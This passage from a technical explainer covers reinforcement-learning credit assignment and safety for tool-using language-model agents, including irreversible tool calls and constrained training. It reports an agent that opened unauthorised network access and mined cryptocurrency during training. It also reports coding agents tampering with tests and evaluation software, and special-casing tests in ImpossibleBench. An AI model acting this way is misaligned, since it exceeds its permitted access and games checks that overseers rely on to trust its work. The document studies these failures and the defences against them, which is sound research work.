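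The full method, MPO, uses centred credit and corrects for policy changes with the product of all the token ratios in a turn, where ROME uses their geometric mean. The two can differ greatly. If each of 100 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is 2.7 and the geometric mean is 1.01. The scores below are for Qwen3-4B on web-search questions, general-assistant tasks and expert-level exam questions:

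| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.9% | 31.7% | 7.2% |
| Best other method on each test | 43.8% | 35.6% | 9.3% |
| MPO with turn credit only | 41.8% | 34.2% | 7.9% |
| MPO with token ratios | 45.7% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Full MPO | 48.1% | 39.5% | 9.9% |

Restoring differences within turns, with everything else unchanged, added 6.3, 5.3 and 2.0 points. Correcting by turn rather than by token added 2.4, 3.1 and 1.0 points. The full method also led on two other sets of agent tasks and with a 30-billion-parameter model, though there its lead on the exam questions was only 0.1 points. Each setting had one training run, so the smallest gaps could be due to chance.

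For HyGAE, Zhang and colleagues prove that assigning credit by turn, by token or by any mixture of the two gives the same expected gradient if the advantages are exact and the discounts match. The choice matters because advantages have to be estimated in practice. The paper's bounds suggest that turn-level estimates have less bias but more variance than token-level ones.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter model that reads images on five kinds of task, including puzzles, navigation and robot control. HyGAE had an average success rate of 91%, compared with 81% for PPO by token, 47% for PPO by turn and 38% for GRPO. They also varied the share of turn credit in the mixture:

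| Share of turn credit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 59% | 64% | 83% | 78% | 38% |
| FrozenLake | 72% | 76% | 80% | 73% | 70% |
| Robot tasks | 98% | 73% | 100% | 73% | 25% |

An equal mixture was best on all three, but results on the robot tasks rose and fell in a way no simple trade-off explains. Training runs also varied a lot. On Sokoban, PPO's success rate was 58% with a standard deviation of 21 points, compared with 82% and 7 points for HyGAE.

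The two papers' results differ on which level is better on its own. Turn credit alone slightly outscored PPO on the search tasks and did far worse on the visual ones. However, the visual experiment changed the critic's training target along with the credit, because the same mixing share set both. With turn credit alone, PPO scored zero on three of the four robot tasks, which looks more like a failure of training than evidence that the turn is the wrong unit.

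## Side effects, irreversible calls and an executor the agent can change

A tool call affects training only through the rewards that follow it, however the trainer divides a run into decisions. The people responsible for an agent also care about effects that the reward leaves out. The token-level model does not mark which effects are permanent, gives no weight to effects outside the reward, and assumes that the agent cannot change the executor or the verifier.

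### A comma and a payment are both one step

In the token-by-token warehouse run, the comma and the closing bracket in the reservation call each count as one action, but only the bracket takes units off sale. In a call to a payment tool, the closing bracket would move money.

Compare two mistakes. In one, the agent checks the wrong item. In the other, it reserves three units instead of two.

| | `stock(2)` | `reserve(7, 3)` |
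|---|---|---|
| Number of actions | 3 | 5 |
| Change to the context | The call and a number | The call and a confirmation |
| Change to the warehouse | None | Three fewer free units |
| Can the run still succeed? | Yes | No |

The agent can recover from the wrong stock check by checking item 7, but after the wrong reservation it cannot satisfy the verifier, because it has no tool for cancelling. The state's value is then 0. However, a value can also be low because the current policy rarely repairs a mistake it could repair, so values alone do not identify permanent damage.

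In classical planning, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the earlier state. By this definition, every token is irreversible when the state is a context that only grows.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, therefore separate the agent's context, which a harness can always cut back, from the state of the world, which it can restore only in part. They sort actions by their effect on the world:

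- Idempotent actions, such as `stock(7)`, leave the world unchanged.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Irreversible actions have no affordable remedy. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

Their formula for the idempotent class requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file also meets that condition, so their definition in words is safer.

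If a harness cuts the context back to a point before `reserve(7, 3)`, the three units stay reserved. When a user changes the instruction halfway through a run, better planning cannot remove the loss caused by irreversible calls the agent has already made. Zhai and colleagues conclude that developers should either change the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel calls, or postpone the irreversible steps.

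They also propose measuring the share $\rho$ of a task's tools that are idempotent or reversible, and state that a run of $n$ actions contains on average at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions that are neither. This need not hold, because $\rho$ is a share of tools, not of calls. The warehouse has $\rho = 1/2$, but a run with nine stock checks and one reservation contains one irreversible call, while the formula gives at least five.

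### Why an agent cannot try several payments

Sampling several answers and keeping the best improves accuracy on maths problems, but it doesn't work when every attempt changes the same environment. If each answer to a maths problem is right 80% of the time and a checker can recognise a right one, four independent attempts succeed 99.8% of the time. Four attempts at the warehouse reservation leave four reservations, and the verifier returns 0 even if each is for two units of item 7. In *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents*, Guo, Domingues and colleagues (2025) make the same point about payments, where nobody would be satisfied that one of several executed payments was correct. A trainer can avoid this by giving each rollout its own copy of the environment, but a deployed agent has only one warehouse.

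Their alternative is for the model to generate several candidate calls, predict the result of each and execute only the most promising. On a set of function-calling tests, this raised the success rate from 84.3% with one candidate to 87.7% with four and 88.4% with 64. The model predicted only whether a call would pass or fail the test, and an early version was right 93.6% of the time.

### Effects that never reach the reward

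Let $x$ be the outcomes of a run that the reward depends on and $y$ everything else the run changes. The expected return is $\mathbb{E}[R(x)]$. If two calls lead to the same $x$ and differ only in $y$, they have the same advantage, so the training signal does not favour either.

Suppose each stock check locks the item for a second, so that nobody else can order it. The result `8` doesn't show the lock, and the verifier's score counts neither the lock nor its effect on other customers. If another customer normally orders the item before the agent can reserve it in 5% of runs, an agent that repeats the check just before reserving would avoid those failures. Training would then favour the extra check because of the lock.

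*Let It Flow* reports a far more serious case from the reinforcement learning of ROME. A firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. The developers first treated it as an ordinary security incident, such as a configuration error or an outside attack. But the violations recurred across several runs, at times that matched episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The agent had opened unauthorised network access and used computing capacity meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither activity was part of the tasks or needed to complete them.

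The developers could trace the violations to the agent because its commands were in the logs, but the training curves had not alerted them. A reward for completing the task has no term for stolen computing time. If a run that included mining passed its tests, that reward would have given the mining commands positive credit along with the useful ones.

The paper calls these behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Its account of the incident gives no figures showing how often they occurred or whether the runs containing them earned more reward. The incident is therefore strong evidence that a task reward can miss harmful behaviour, but weak evidence that the reward caused it. The developers responded by building tasks with hidden security hazards and pairing them with safe example runs for later training.

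### When the agent can edit its harness or its tests

An MDP assumes that the agent's actions do not change the transition function or the reward function. This is reasonable for the warehouse agent, which can affect the database only through two functions. But a coding agent usually has a command line, and its harness, memory files and tests may be ordinary files on the same machine. Editing the harness's rule for shortening the context can change which state follows the same token, and editing the tests can change the reward for the same program.

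Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe the general problem in *Embedded Agency*. Standard theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment, like someone who affects a video game only through the controller. A real agent is part of the environment it acts on. They imagine programmers who press a reward button whenever a system does something they like. A system that plans to maximise its reward does better by taking control of the button than by working out what the programmers want. This is known as wireheading.

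A language model trained by policy gradients does not necessarily plan for reward in this way, but training can reinforce tampering once it occurs in a rollout.

Coding agents sometimes tamper with their own evaluation during training. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, analyses rollouts from the training of a coding model. The reward came from running tests on the final state of the code, regardless of how the agent had reached it. The agent tampered with the tests in 3.7% of rollouts and with the evaluation software in 8.3%.

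Rollouts in which the agent altered the tests passed 47% of the time, and those in which it altered the evaluation software passed 41%, compared with 60% for all rollouts. The developers had already closed some known loopholes, which may have made tampering less effective, but the agent may also have tampered mostly on tasks it was failing anyway. Rollouts in which the agent retrieved an existing solution passed 72% of the time, so a reward based only on the tests would tend to reinforce that shortcut.

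### Adding the missing facts to the state

An editable harness does not by itself defeat the mathematics. Suppose the state $s$ includes the harness's code, the program $f_s$ that the agent is working on and the tests $T_s$ currently on the disk. The transition is then the fixed rule "run whatever the harness code now contains", and the reward is the equally fixed rule

$$R(s) = T_s(f_s)$$

This is again a valid MDP, but its best policy edits the tests whenever that is easier than repairing the program. To make repair the better choice, the developer has to define the reward by the original tests, $T_0(f_s)$, and keep a copy the agent cannot change.

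Adding a missing fact to the state works best when the fact is easy to measure. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) adds the agent's remaining tool calls and tokens to the state, and each successful tool call lowers the remaining call count by one. A lock on an item or an open network connection could also be a state variable. Somebody has to decide which facts to include, and the software has to measure them. The policy can respond to these facts only if they also appear in the context. Even then, training doesn't account for them unless the reward or a constraint refers to them.

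### A cost with a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions $c_j$ to the MDP, each with a limit $\xi_j$. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, set out this definition alongside the token-level MDP for text:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_j(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le \xi_j \;\text{ for every } j$$

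Unlike a limit, a penalty in the reward lets an agent accept a bad outcome in exchange for a larger gain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if it expects to gain more elsewhere.

With a speed weight of 1, the earlier warehouse agent gets more reward by skipping the stock check, although this leads to a forbidden reservation in 5% of runs. A penalty for each forbidden reservation would make checking the better choice only if it were above about 2.2, and that threshold changes with the speed weight. In a CMDP, the developer can instead count forbidden reservations and limit their undiscounted average to, say, 0.01 per run.

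However, the limit applies to an average. Skipping the check every time would produce an average of 0.05 forbidden reservations per run, so the best permitted policy skips it in one run out of five. Over 10,000 runs, this policy produces about 100 forbidden reservations.

Rare disasters and frequent small losses can also have the same average cost. A cost of 100 in one run out of 10,000 and a cost of 1 in one run out of 100 both average 0.01 per run. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that some versions replace the expected cost with a measure of the worst cases. Over the worst 0.1% of runs, the average cost is 10 in the first case and 1 in the second. A hard budget is stricter because it applies to every run. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), each tool call has a price and the agent must finish within a fixed budget.

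The harm a tool call might do is harder to specify than its price. Chen and colleagues think constraints on language are too complex and context-dependent to specify by hand, so they learn them from examples labelled safe or unsafe. For tool calls, the labels would also have to cover effects outside the text. In ROME's training, a penalty for each firewall alert would have made the incident count to some degree, but only if somebody had already connected the firewall to the trainer.

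The Qwen Team added a similar signal as a penalty rather than a limit. A monitor read each complete run and penalised suspicious access to information. Across three sets of software tasks, the share of runs that passed without flagged access rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, and the share that passed with it fell from 28.6% to 0.6%. The same monitor produced these figures, so they omit any suspicious access it missed.

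### A permission check at the completed call

Constrained training does not guarantee that any particular run is safe, and a plan that was valid when the agent made it can become invalid during execution. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, gives both as reasons to keep checks at run time. For a tool-using agent, the natural place is the completed call, when the tool and all its arguments are known but nothing has yet run. If $w$ is the state of the world, the executor's rule for the closing token becomes

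$$(c, w) \xrightarrow{\;a\;} \begin{cases} (c \cdot a \cdot o,\; w') & \text{if the check permits the call} \\ (c \cdot a \cdot \text{refusal},\; w) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The check is part of the transition, so it applies in every run and to every policy, trained or not. It can also hold `reserve(7, 20)` for approval while letting `stock(7)` through, a distinction the action set doesn't make.

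Someone has to specify which calls need approval. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, describes four labels a provider can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. A harness might run a read-only tool at once and ask the user before running a destructive one. The labels are only hints, because a provider can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files.

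A label on a whole tool is also too coarse if the effect depends on the arguments. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts calls to 536 tools into five classes, using rules that can depend on the arguments. It counts restoration as exact only if the earlier state was fully recorded, the agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A cancelled reservation can fail the last condition. The shelf has eight free units again, but a customer who found too few in the meantime may have bought elsewhere. Restoring a saved copy of the database could also erase orders that arrived after the agent's mistake.

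People disagree about such classes. When one author reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original draft, and 67 were higher. Approvals also take time. On 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, the system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

File permissions can protect tests in the same way. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in coding tasks to contradict the written instructions, so an agent could pass only by violating the instructions. GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks, although its prompt told it not to modify the tests. Hiding the tests reduced such passes to almost zero but also made agents worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the edits and preserved performance. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Read-only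 access did not stop agents from writing programs that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer.

The grader in *FrogNano* (2026) lets the agent edit test files but restores the originals before scoring, so the edits don't affect the reward. This keeps the reward rule fixed, as the MDP assumes, provided that the developer has identified every file the score depends on and the agent cannot access the stored originals or the program that restores them.
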